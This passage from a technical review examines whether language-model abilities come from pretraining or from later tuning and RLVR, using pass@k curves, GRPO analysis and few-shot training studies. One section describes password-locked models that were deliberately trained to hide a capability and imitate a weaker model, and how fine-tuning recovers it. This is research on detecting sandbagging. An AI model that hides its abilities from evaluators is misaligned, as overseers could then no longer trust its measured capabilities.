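Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining limits tuned models much as it limits base models, with some added influence from the tuning data. The results on the six tasks furthest from that data fit this conclusion, since the tuned models solved nothing that the base model couldn't solve from examples. The language inference results are harder to reconcile with it. Llama-2 13B scored 51.2 on MNLI after tuning on everything except inference tasks, while the base model with MNLI examples in its prompt scored 41.5. Adding a different inference task to the tuning raised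 the score to 56.5, and adding MNLI itself raised it to 64.8. The overall trend wasn't statistically significant, since there were so few target tasks. Still, tuning on other tasks seems to have improved this model's MNLI score more than putting MNLI examples in the prompt could. Either the model learned something from tuning that transferred, or a handful of examples is a weak way to elicit this skill. Either way, a base model's few-shot score isn't a reliable ceiling for the tuned model.

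### Base models ahead on arithmetic

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports cases in which the base model far outperforms the instruction-tuned one. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues tested 16 models with 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters and scored them by pass@20. Some of their GSM8K scores follow.

| Model | Base, zero-shot | Tuned, zero-shot | Base, 8 examples | Tuned, 8 examples |
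|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.50 | 84.84 | 83.25 | 85.82 |
| Llama-3B | 56.71 | 61.86 | 73.92 | 81.27 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.72 | 67.02 | 96.21 | 97.42 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.82 | 58.15 | 95.37 | 91.51 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.86 | 67.63 | 97.88 | 95.83 |

Llama3-70B has the largest zero-shot gap, with the base model scoring 32.67 points higher than the tuned model. Adding eight examples to the prompt raises the tuned model's score by 33.36 points and the base model's by only 4.55, which reduces the gap to 3.86. Munjal and colleagues suggest that tuning changes how a prompt brings out reasoning and makes models more dependent on examples.

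In the table, the tuned Qwen3-0.6B scores 17 points higher without examples than the tuned Kimi-K2, which has a trillion parameters. The smaller model is unlikely to be better at grade-school maths, and the order reverses with eight examples, so something other than mathematical ability must be lowering the larger tuned models' scores.

### Tuned models ahead on population statistics

By contrast, *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) found that tuned models matched or outperformed their base versions overall in all five pairs it compared. The comparison used 94 tasks that test whether models know statistics about the US population, such as how likely a person of a given age, sex and education is to own a home. After tuning, scores rose from zero on a number of tasks and fell on a few.

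What a rise from zero means depends on the scoring rule, which is essentially

S = 100 × max(1 − D_model / D_baseline, 0)

D_model is the distance between the model's probabilities and the survey's. D_baseline is the same distance for a trivial answer, either 50% for every group or the more common outcome for every group, whichever is closer to the survey. Suppose D_baseline is 0.40. If tuning cuts D_model from 0.80 to 0.41, the score stays at 0, but a cut from 0.41 to 0.36 raises it to 10. The score therefore reflects only the smaller improvement, and a base model that scores 0 may still contain relevant information.

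The models that improved were also weak at these tasks. The best open-weight model averaged 33 out of 100 with the more favourable way of asking. On a subset of the tasks, answering with the overall population average for every group would have scored about 46. This may be why the main text says that tuning "does not substantially change" performance, although every tuned model scored at least as well as its base version.

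### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the two studies obtained and marked the answers. For base models, Munjal and colleagues used *chain-of-thought decoding*, which starts the 20 answers with 20 different first tokens. For tuned models, they sampled at a temperature of 0.05, which is so low that the model nearly always picks its most probable token and the 20 answers can be almost identical. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 98.8% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts, but 20 copies of one attempt still have only a 20% chance. They leave a test using the same sampling method for both kinds of model to future work. The difference in sampling can't be the whole explanation, though, since the larger tuned models scored above 90 with eight examples under the same sampling settings.

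The answers were also extracted differently. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a structured data format, and a program tried to repair malformed output. The base models wrote freely, and a small helper model picked out the first final answer. A tuned model that did the sum correctly but broke the format could lose the point. Eight examples may have helped mainly by showing what a complete answer looks like. That would explain why five tuned models, from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, all scored between 58 and 70 without examples and above 91 with them. This is a guess, because Munjal and colleagues don't report how many failures were due to formatting.

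Bigoulaeva and colleagues met a clearer case. Their standard tuned version of Mistral 7B scored 1.9 on GSM8K, while another version, which they had tuned to write worked examples before answering, scored 53.3. The standard version tended to keep writing after its answer, or to list every option with a tick or a cross beside it, so the scoring program often couldn't tell which option it had chosen. Plečko and colleagues avoided this by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters, a method that needs no readable reply. (Format becomes a bigger obstacle still when a base model has to write commands for tools.)

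The choice of grader can nearly remove the gap between a base model and its tuned version. On Math-500, a set of harder maths problems, one grading program put the base Qwen3-14B 10.8 points ahead of the tuned version, and another put it 0.8 ahead. The tuned model's score on altered versions of such problems was 38 points lower with the first grader and 16 lower with the second. Munjal and colleagues treat these drops as a sign that tuned models reason less robustly, but they give no scores for base models on the altered problems, so tuning may not be the cause.

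Another difference is whether the prompt lets the model reason. On MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations, the tuned Kimi-K2 scored 38.0 when it had to answer directly and 70.1 when the prompt asked for step-by-step thinking. The base model's score is 76.2 in both comparisons, because its decoding method searches for reasoned answers anyway. Telling the tuned model to reason therefore cuts the gap from about 38 points to about 6. The MedCalc results deserve less weight in any case, because the base scores for two models from different developers, SmolLM-3B and Llama-3B, match to the second decimal in six of the seven categories, which looks like a copying error.

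Besides the test procedure, results depend on how much tuning-like material a base model has already seen, such as the instruction data in Olmo 3's midtraining. On Math-500, tuning raised Llama-3B from 29.0 to 67.2 but raised Qwen3-0.6B, a model about a fifth of the size, only from 75.0 to 78.0. Munjal and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly benefits small models, but size can't explain the difference between these two. A more likely explanation is that the Qwen base model had already trained on plenty of worked mathematics before the stage labelled "tuning". If so, the 35-point difference between the two gains partly reflects where each developer drew the line between stages.

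Which model does better also depends on the kind of task. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) compares Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters on two small grammar tests. The base models did slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", which resembles ordinary text prediction. The tuned models did much better at choosing between "is" and "are" in sentences that involved some maths, which was a focus of their later training.

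### What a score gap can establish

A high base score is more informative than a low one. The base Llama-2 13B gets 58% of GSM8K questions right with worked examples in its prompt. Those examples don't contain the answers, so pretraining must have supplied most of the necessary arithmetic. This limits how much of the tuned model's 51% can be attributed to instruction tuning. A low base score may only mean that the model didn't attempt the task or that the scoring program missed a correct answer. A gap between the base and tuned models is therefore better evidence that tuning taught the capability if it persists across several prompt formats, with worked examples, and under more than one grader.

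*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2025) distinguishes a model's linguistic competence, measured from its internal representations, from its performance on language tests. Instruction tuning improved performance but changed competence little. A base model and its instruction-tuned version can therefore score very differently even when what they represent internally differs little, at least for grammar and word meaning.

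A gap that remains after all these checks reflects the combined effect of everything done to the model between the two checkpoints. For most released models, that includes several stages of post-training, and Munjal and colleagues make no claim about which part was responsible. Bigoulaeva and colleagues can be more specific because they ran a single stage of tuning on known data and varied the tasks in it.

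The absence of a gap can also be misleading, especially with pass@20. A model that solves a problem on 20% of independent attempts would score 98.8%, and one that solves it on 95% would score almost 100%. A test that reports only pass@20 would therefore show almost no effect from tuning that raised a model's success rate from 20% to 95%.

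## Repeated sampling before and after reinforcement learning

Pass@20 counts a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts succeeds, so it can hide a large gain in reliability, but this also makes repeated sampling useful for attribution. If a model already solves a problem in a few of many attempts, later training that makes it succeed every time can't be the only source of the solution. Researchers have used this argument mainly to assess reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), on problems that have a single checkable answer and don't involve tools.

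### What a rare success implies

Suppose a base model solves a maths problem in 2% of independent attempts before RLVR and 60% after. The base model had a 92.5% chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts. If those correct answers rest on sound reasoning, RLVR only made an existing solution more likely.

Researchers plot pass@k against k for both models across a whole benchmark. If RLVR enabled the model to solve many new problems, the trained model's curve should stay higher even at large k. If it only made existing solutions more likely, the base model's curve should catch up, and it can even overtake if training made some solutions rarer. For example, if a benchmark has two problems, the base model might solve each 2% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. The trained model then leads 45% to 2% with one attempt per problem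 but trails 50% to 92.5% with 128 attempts.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a small example of the original model catching up through repeated sampling. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 29 GSM8K problems wrong when it always chose its most probable next token, but got them right after reinforcement learning. With 64 random samples per problem, the original model solved all 29. Its individual samples were correct 23.5% of the time, so correct answers weren't especially rare.

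### The crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this comparison on a much larger scale. For maths, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with public versions trained with RLVR directly after pretraining. They added two stronger RLVR models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. For code and for maths problems with images, the starting checkpoints had already been instruction-tuned or trained on another model's reasoning, so those comparisons isolate the effect of RLVR but are less informative about pretraining.

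The six maths benchmarks ranged from GSM8K to AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. The largest k was 128 on the easier sets and 1,024 on AIME24 and AMC23, another competition set. Both models in each pair got the same prompt. It had no worked examples, which puts a base model at a disadvantage and makes its results at large k more striking.

The RLVR models were ahead with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Oat-Zero and DAPO started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME24 but still fell behind as k rose. The pattern was the same on code and image problems.

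Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model solved. On AIME24, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its RLVR version solved 19, all of which Qwen2.5-7B had also solved. In a run of about 50 coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RLVR version solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

A model can reach a correct final answer through bad reasoning, so they checked the reasoning by hand on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model and the RLVR model each had 25 such problems. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of them, and the RLVR model to 23. For AIME24, they first removed problems that a model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, which left 18. The base model had a sound solution to 5 of the 6 hard problems that they could judge, and the RLVR model to 4 of 6. On the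 image problems, both models had sound solutions to 7 of 8. These samples are small, but they are evidence that the base models' successes were not just guesswork.

Their other evidence that RLVR adds no new reasoning is weaker. They measured *perplexity*, which is low when a model gives high average probability to each token of a text. Under the base model, the RLVR model's solutions had perplexities similar to those of the base model's own more typical output. But this test covered only two AIME24 problems. Also, a 1,000-token solution with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of only about 10⁻⁷⁹. Low perplexity therefore shows that a solution resembles what the base model writes, but doesn't show that the base model would find it.

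For contrast, they tested a model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. Its curve stayed well above the base model's at every k, so the method can detect an expansion in capability.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the limit on what current RLVR models can reason out. Their own controlled runs are less uniform than that. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a competition set, with six reinforcement learning algorithms. Two of these, GRPO and Reinforce++, gave the following scores:

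| Model | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |

All six algorithms finished slightly above the base model at pass@256 on MATH500, and three did on the Omni-MATH test set. Differences of a point or less on a few hundred problems are weak evidence of a gain or a loss. Longer training clearly lowered GRPO's pass@256, even on its training problems, where it fell from 67.2 to 64.3 while pass@1 rose from 9.9 to 42.5.

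### How firm the crossings are

Two pass@k curves can cross by chance. Error bars at each k can't rule this out, because the estimates for neighbouring values of k reuse the same attempts. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) puts one confidence band around the whole difference between the curves. Yang counts a crossing only if the band lies above zero at some k and below zero at a larger one.

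Yang tested nine public RLVR models this way, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, on 1,000 problems. With the usual limits on response length, only one narrowly passed, and none did after a correction for running many tests. That doesn't prove the curves never cross, since a test with too little data can miss a small loss.

A tight limit on response length hid some of what one starting model could do. At a limit of about 8,000 tokens, 30.6% of its answers hit the limit and scored zero, compared with 12.2% for DeepScaleR, its RLVR version, and the two models' curves did not cross. At 16,000 tokens the curves crossed, but not significantly, and at 32,000 the crossing was significant.

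With the longer limit and 1,060 fresh competition problems, two 1.5-billion-parameter RLVR models did fall behind their starting model, at some k between about 10 and 60. The data did not support a loss for either of two 7B models. Yang also ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in four configurations and sampled up to 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 problems. All four fell behind the base model near k = 200 and stayed behind. A version trained with SFT instead of GRPO stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

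The crossings are real for some models, even though performance on hard problems improved on average after RLVR. For 2% to 3% of the problems that the starting model could solve, the trained model became locked on a wrong answer. Two AIME problems show both effects. The starting model solved each in 14 of 128 attempts, while the trained model solved one in 105 of 128 and the other in none. The overall curve at large k mostly reflects the small group of locked problems, so it is a poor guide to whether training helped on the rest.

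### Can training reward what a model never samples?

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a ceiling. GRPO, the most common RLVR algorithm in these studies, samples a group of answers to each problem and gives answer i the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With one success among eight answers, the correct one gets a weight of about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4, so the update favours the correct answer. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) treats pass@k as a measure of what RLVR could achieve for this reason: training can only reinforce correct reasoning that the model manages to sample.

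Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025) state this formally in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*. They say a model has the capacity to answer a question if it gives the correct answer a nonzero probability. Since reweighting can't raise a probability of zero, as Li and Liu's formula showed, they infer that such training amplifies existing abilities and can't add new ones.

The mathematics is right, but the condition almost never holds, because language models compute probabilities with softmax, a function that gives every token some probability above zero. By this definition, even Harding and Sharadin's random-token program has the capacity to answer any question, so the ceiling sets no practical limit. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) accept this point in *The Invisible Leash* and instead examine which solutions a model can reach with a stated number of samples.

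A second problem is that each RLVR update changes the weights and the next round samples from the changed model, so RLVR isn't a single reweighting of a fixed model. A solution's probability may rise from one in a million to one in a thousand because the model was trained on easier problems that share some of the solution's steps, and GRPO can then start to reward it directly.

Falling coverage is evidence of such spillover. Wu and colleagues prove that if training exactly reweighted the answers to each question separately, pass@k could not fall for any k. It does fall in real runs, so training on some questions must affect the answers to others. The argument does not imply that all of these effects are harmful.

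### Longer training: ProRL

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argued that earlier RLVR runs had been too short. Its long runs penalized the model for straying from a reference model but periodically reset that reference to a newer checkpoint, which let the model move further from the original. The runs started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so "base" in this dispute means a post-trained checkpoint.

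Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, compared it with its starting model question by question. These are some of the results, in percent of questions solved:

| Task | Start, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Largest k | Start, largest k | ProRL, largest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12 | 96 | 2,048 | 100 | 100 |
| Dice puzzles | 0 | 18 | 8,192 | 100 | 100 |
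| Counting legs | 4 | 28 | 1,024 | 40 | 30 |
| AIME 2024 | 31 | 46 | 8,192 | 93 | 83 |

On the dice puzzles, whether reinforcement learning appears to have added a new ability depends heavily on k, the number of attempts. With four attempts, ProRL solved 82% of the puzzles and the starting model solved none. The starting model reached 48% at 1,024 attempts and 100% only at 8,192, whereas ProRL needed 32 attempts to reach 100%. On three other puzzle types, including graph colouring with 20 vertices, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest k tested.

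Across about 3,400 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that its starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside maths. Chance affects both counts, because a question that a model solves once in several thousand attempts may be counted as solved or unsolved by luck. But if training had changed nothing, gains and losses should have been about equal. The excess of losses suggests that training really narrowed the range of questions the model could solve, and the lasting leads on a few puzzles suggest that ProRL also gained some ability on those.

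A fall in the total therefore doesn't rule out new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during training. That result alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model with a true success rate of 0.2% on a problem has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and then a 40% chance of solving it at least once in the next 256 with no training. More convincingly, the paper found that training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 on the benchmarks as a whole, while training on easier problems could lower it. Much of the lost coverage may therefore come from continued practice on problems the model can already solve.

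### From 0% to 100%

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) present the strongest challenge to the ceiling in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They wanted a task that no model could have seen in pretraining, so they adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. They wrote a new programming language for the game and generated new puzzles. In the HAS family of puzzles, the model has to write a program that accepts a tape only if it contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

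Their starting model, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. If we treat those 12,800 attempts as independent, its average success rate is very probably below 1 in 4,000.

GRPO with a reward only for fully correct programs did not improve the model, as the support argument predicts. Sun and colleagues then rewarded programs for the share of test cases they passed. This gave the model something to learn from, but progress soon stalled with almost no fully correct programs. So they used partial credit only as a warm-up, then switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

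That result is hard to describe as making a known solution more frequent, because the starting model was far from solving these puzzles in any practical number of attempts and the finished model solved all of them. It is still consistent with the rule that training can't reward what the model never samples. The model did sample half-working programs, and partial credit for these led it towards programs that worked. The long plateau was also a very large search, in which the model sampled about 346,000 programs over 450 steps, with 48 puzzles per step and 16 attempts per puzzle.

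The recipe failed on a harder family, PREPEND, where fully correct programs never appeared even with partial credit. Sun and colleagues also tried replacing partial credit with practice on related puzzles. Practice on matching repeated patterns led to success on HAS, but practice on puzzles that treat the tape as a number did not, though the two kinds of puzzle were about equally difficult. This fits the idea that RLVR builds on parts the model already has and needs a route from those parts to the full solution.

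The experiment shows that zero successes in 128 attempts doesn't guarantee that RLVR will fail. Because the experiment starts from an instruction-tuned model, it can't show how much of the final skill came from pretraining.

### New skills from more reliable steps

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that combines parts of both positions, based on how success rates multiply across steps. If RLVR raises a model's reliability from 30% to 70% on each of five steps, its success rate on the whole problem rises from 0.24% to 16.8%.

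They count a task as impossible for a model if its success rate is below 2.3%, roughly the highest rate compatible, at 95% confidence, with 128 failures in a row. They count it as reliably solvable at 12.5%, where eight attempts yield one success on average. The five-step problem thus moves from impossible to reliably solvable, although no step is new.

To test this, they trained models only on single operations in four invented systems of algebra, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. One system adds letters position by position and wraps round after Z, so that A,C,Z combined with B,B,C gives B,D,B. After 100 steps of GRPO, models could reliably solve 22.6% of the test problems they had previously failed in all 128 attempts, with an average success rate of about 60%. The success rate on a chain also correlated with the product of the success rates on its steps, with coefficients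 from 0.69 to 0.96. Most of the starting models were instruction-tuned, so this comparison is also between stages of post-training.

The example also shows why the two camps can disagree about the same model even when they agree on every measured probability. At a success rate of 0.24%, the model has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues, who use k = 1,024 on AIME24, would probably credit that solution to the base model. Wang and colleagues call the task impossible before RLVR and credit the training. As Li and Liu's account implies, whether the base model gets the credit depends on the sampling budget.

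These researchers agree on part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues also found that training made some single operations less accurate, especially in Llama and Gemma models, which matches the losses measured by Wu and colleagues and by Yang.

### Guesses, budgets and temperature

Guessing becomes a serious problem at large values of k. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so picking at random has a 64% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Models don't guess uniformly, and Yue and colleagues' reading of solutions suggests that guesses explain only a minority of the successes on hard problems. Still, *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) is right that pass@k mixes ability with chance at large k, most of all when answers are short numbers. Guessing is less of a problem for code, since a program is very unlikely to pass a good set of tests by chance.

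One way to limit guessing is to keep k small. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values between 2 and 32, and *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) stops at 8 while using pass@k to measure how far training expands a model's reasoning. But a small k undermines claims that training produced new abilities. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has only a 7.7% chance of solving it at least once in eight, so a gain at k = 8 can easily be an old solution that became more common.

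No finite k can establish that a solution is absent. Wu and colleagues give the bound: after n failures in a row, the success rate is, with 95% confidence, at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The upper bound on the success rate is 2.3% after 128 failures and 0.037% after 8,192. Even the second figure allows for one success in about 2,700 attempts. Reporting this bound for each problem would be better than writing that the base model "can't" solve it.

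Results also depend on how the software draws tokens. Temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so values below 1 favour likely tokens. Top-p sampling then keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a chosen total probability. Yue and colleagues, Wu and colleagues in part of their work, and Yang all used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, the base model takes the right first step towards a solution 10% of the time and one particular wrong step the other 90%. At a temperature of 0.6, the right step's probability falls to 2.5%. The wrong step now has more than 95% of the probability, so top-p sampling discards the right one. Under these settings, the model will never produce that solution, whatever the value of k.

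The sampler can therefore produce the probabilities of exactly zero that the support argument requires, although the network never does. Yue and colleagues trained at a temperature of 1 in their controlled runs, so RLVR could have reinforced solutions that the test settings kept the base model from producing, and these would be wrongly counted as new.

Temperature can also bias the comparison the other way. RLVR usually makes a model's answers less varied, so the model gains less from extra attempts at the same temperature. Yue and colleagues therefore raised the RLVR model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its score improved slightly but remained below the base model's at large k. Lack of variety explains some of the lost coverage, but apparently not all of it.

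### Solutions found once in a thousand attempts

Suppose that, after all these precautions, a base model solves a problem with sound reasoning in 0.1% of attempts, and RLVR raises the rate to 50%. Even if the training adds no new solution, the practical gain is large. The base model needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, while the trained model needs five.

Using the base model's rare success also requires a very accurate checker. If a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, it will accept about one correct answer and ten wrong ones from 1,000 attempts, so only 9% of the accepted answers are right. Without a checker, a majority vote would almost certainly pick a wrong answer, so for most users the base model can't usefully solve the problem. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities should still count the success, because an outsider may have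 a reliable way to check answers.

A 0.1% success rate on a problem is more useful to a developer planning a long RLVR run than a short one. A group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing a success, so in a short run the model will probably learn nothing directly from the problem. If the run includes 100 such groups, the chance of at least one success is about 80%, even if training on other problems hasn't raised the success rate.

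## Small amounts of training and changes to internal activations

Repeated sampling looks for solutions among an untrained model's own attempts. Two other kinds of experiment intervene in the model. The first gives the model very little training and measures how much it improves. This relies on Harding and Sharadin's dose argument that success after very little training suggests the ability was already there. The second leaves the weights unchanged, alters the model's internal activations while it runs, and measures how much of a trained model's advantage this reproduces.

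### Abilities hidden on purpose

The dose argument is easiest to check on a model in which researchers have deliberately hidden an ability. For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt included a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. One was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that wrote code like the far smaller Pythia-1B unless the prompt included the password. They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance came back.

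On tasks with long answers, such as code and maths, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the locked capability. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where each demonstration is only a letter, required a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one kind of maths problem also unlocked the others, even when each kind had its own password.

Recovery was less reliable when the demonstrations were poor. Training on answers from Llama-7B, however many were used, left the locked models below their hidden level. Even good demonstrations didn't fully restore the ability to find faults in code, probably because the hidden skill came from reinforcement learning and exceeded what the demonstrations showed. When training used rewards without demonstrations, recovery depended on how often the locked model happened to produce good answers. When it imitated Pythia-1B, it was so bad at maths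 that there was little to reward. In a toy task, small networks locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as networks locked by fine-tuning.

Hofstätter and colleagues later built a stronger lock, which disrupts the model's internal activations when the password is missing. On their coding task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability, while prompting and steering failed.

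These experiments show that a model with a hidden ability usually needs few demonstrations to reveal it. The dose argument depends on the converse, that a model which needs few demonstrations already had the ability. To support that, one would also have to show that models without the ability improve more slowly. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that they specifically trained their models to do the hidden task well, which may have made the ability easier to unlock than one a model acquires naturally.

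### One training example

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, applied RLVR to the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a single maths problem, copied to fill every batch. The model's score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems.

Training on a different problem worked almost as well, reaching 72.8%. The problem is to find the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail, and the base model could already do nearly all of it. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048. The base model reached the correct value, 12.7, in 57.8% of its attempts, but the answer key gives 12.8. It is hard to see what mathematics the model could have learned from this problem.

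The model trained on only one problem, but the training was extensive. It made 1,024 attempts at the problem in every step, for a total of more than 1.4 million by step 1,400, when it started to overfit. Its scores on other problems kept rising long after it had mastered the training problem.

Much of the improvement came from finishing answers properly. The base model put its answer in the required box in only 60% of its MATH500 responses, and about 40% ended in repetition. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any readable final answer, right or wrong, the score reached 65.0%, so 29 of the 37.6 points required no information about which answers were correct. The base model often failed to reach an answer at all. Its low score wasn't simply due to the grader missing correct answers outside the box, because grading by a second model, regardless of the box, also put the base model's accuracy at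 about 36%.

Putting a worked solution to the wind problem in the prompt raised the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training, compared with 79.2% after RLVR on that problem. But training on the wind problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct only from 40.8% to 45.8%, and training on all 1,209 problems raised it only to 43.2%. The large effect of one example therefore reflects Qwen's earlier training to a large extent and may not hold for language models in general.

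### Rewards assigned at random

Shao and colleagues (2025) assigned rewards at random during training. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in RLVR's rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. The gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

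GRPO normally limits, or "clips", how far an update can change each token's probability. One explanation, suggested by Shao and colleagues, is that clipping favours what the model already tends to do. For Qwen, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which helps with maths. Others think the clipping effect is too small to be the explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards mainly change how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, and a narrower spread may bring out reasoning it can already do.

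Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same pattern of memorisation in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-2-7B. Part of the gain may also just be recovery from an unsuitable prompt. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the official chat template sharply reduced the Qwen base models' starting scores.

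*Exploration vs Exploitation* replies that its own training problems don't appear in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. That doesn't rule out memorisation as an explanation for the gains, since a model that has memorised the test problems can improve its score on them whatever it trains on.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, generated new arithmetic problems to avoid leaked test questions. They compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into midtraining. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, so any difference in results had to come from the checkpoints.

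When the pretraining checkpoint had written the stored answers, the midtraining checkpoint's best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. But the average gain over all 16 runs was only 4.5 points, and the other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. Choosing the best run by its test score also uses the correct answers, even though the rewards didn't. The averages are firmer evidence when the midtraining checkpoint had written the stored answers. In that case, the midtraining checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the pretraining checkpoint gained 2.9.

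Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs with a later midtraining checkpoint rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. Neither version contained a problem to solve, so the instruction probably prompted habits of mathematical writing that some runs happened to reinforce.

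Leaked test questions can't explain these gains, but practice on similar exercises could, since OLMo 2's midtraining included material aimed at particular tasks. Random rewards seem able to help a model that can almost do the task because of earlier training.

### The same task training for every model

Developers give their models different amounts of practice on the kind of question in a benchmark, such as multiple-choice exams, and rarely say how much. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this practice "training on the test task" and consider it legitimate, unlike training on the test questions themselves. They propose giving all models the same practice before comparing them.

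"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared dozens of open models on MMLU and GSM8K. Models released after November 2023 scored higher than older ones trained with the same pretraining compute. Fine-tuning every model on the same task data largely removed this advantage. Some abilities that had seemed to emerge only in large models also appeared in smaller ones after this fine-tuning. Much of the newer models' advantage apparently came from earlier training on similar tasks rather than from better pretraining overall.

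The shared dose has to be large enough for this to work. After a handful of examples, a model that has already practised will still be ahead. The adjusted score also answers a different question from the original one, because it measures what a model can do after the extra training. Mao and colleagues define a general quantity of this kind, which they call *reachability*:

Reach_B(θ₀) = sup_A E[ J(A_B(θ₀)) ]

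Here θ₀ is the starting checkpoint, J is the test score, B is the training budget, and A is any permitted training procedure. The formula averages each procedure's results over many runs (E), then takes the highest average (sup). By this definition, the average gain of 4.5 points is more relevant than the single run that reached 80%.

Giving models the same task training can also reveal differences that their original scores don't show. Two OLMo 2 checkpoints each scored 3.5% on the synthetic arithmetic. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

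### Steering a base model

Training always leaves open whether the model already had the ability or learned it during the experiment. Changing a model's activations avoids updating its weights. At each layer, a network represents each token as a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and the next layer computes from that list. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the list has 1,536 entries. A *steering vector* is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations to change what the model writes:

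h′ = h + αv

where h is the original activation, v is the steering vector, and α is the strength. One way to make a vector for checking one's work is to average the activations over sentences that check a result and subtract the average over other sentences. Adding that vector halfway through a solution should make the model more likely to go back over a calculation.

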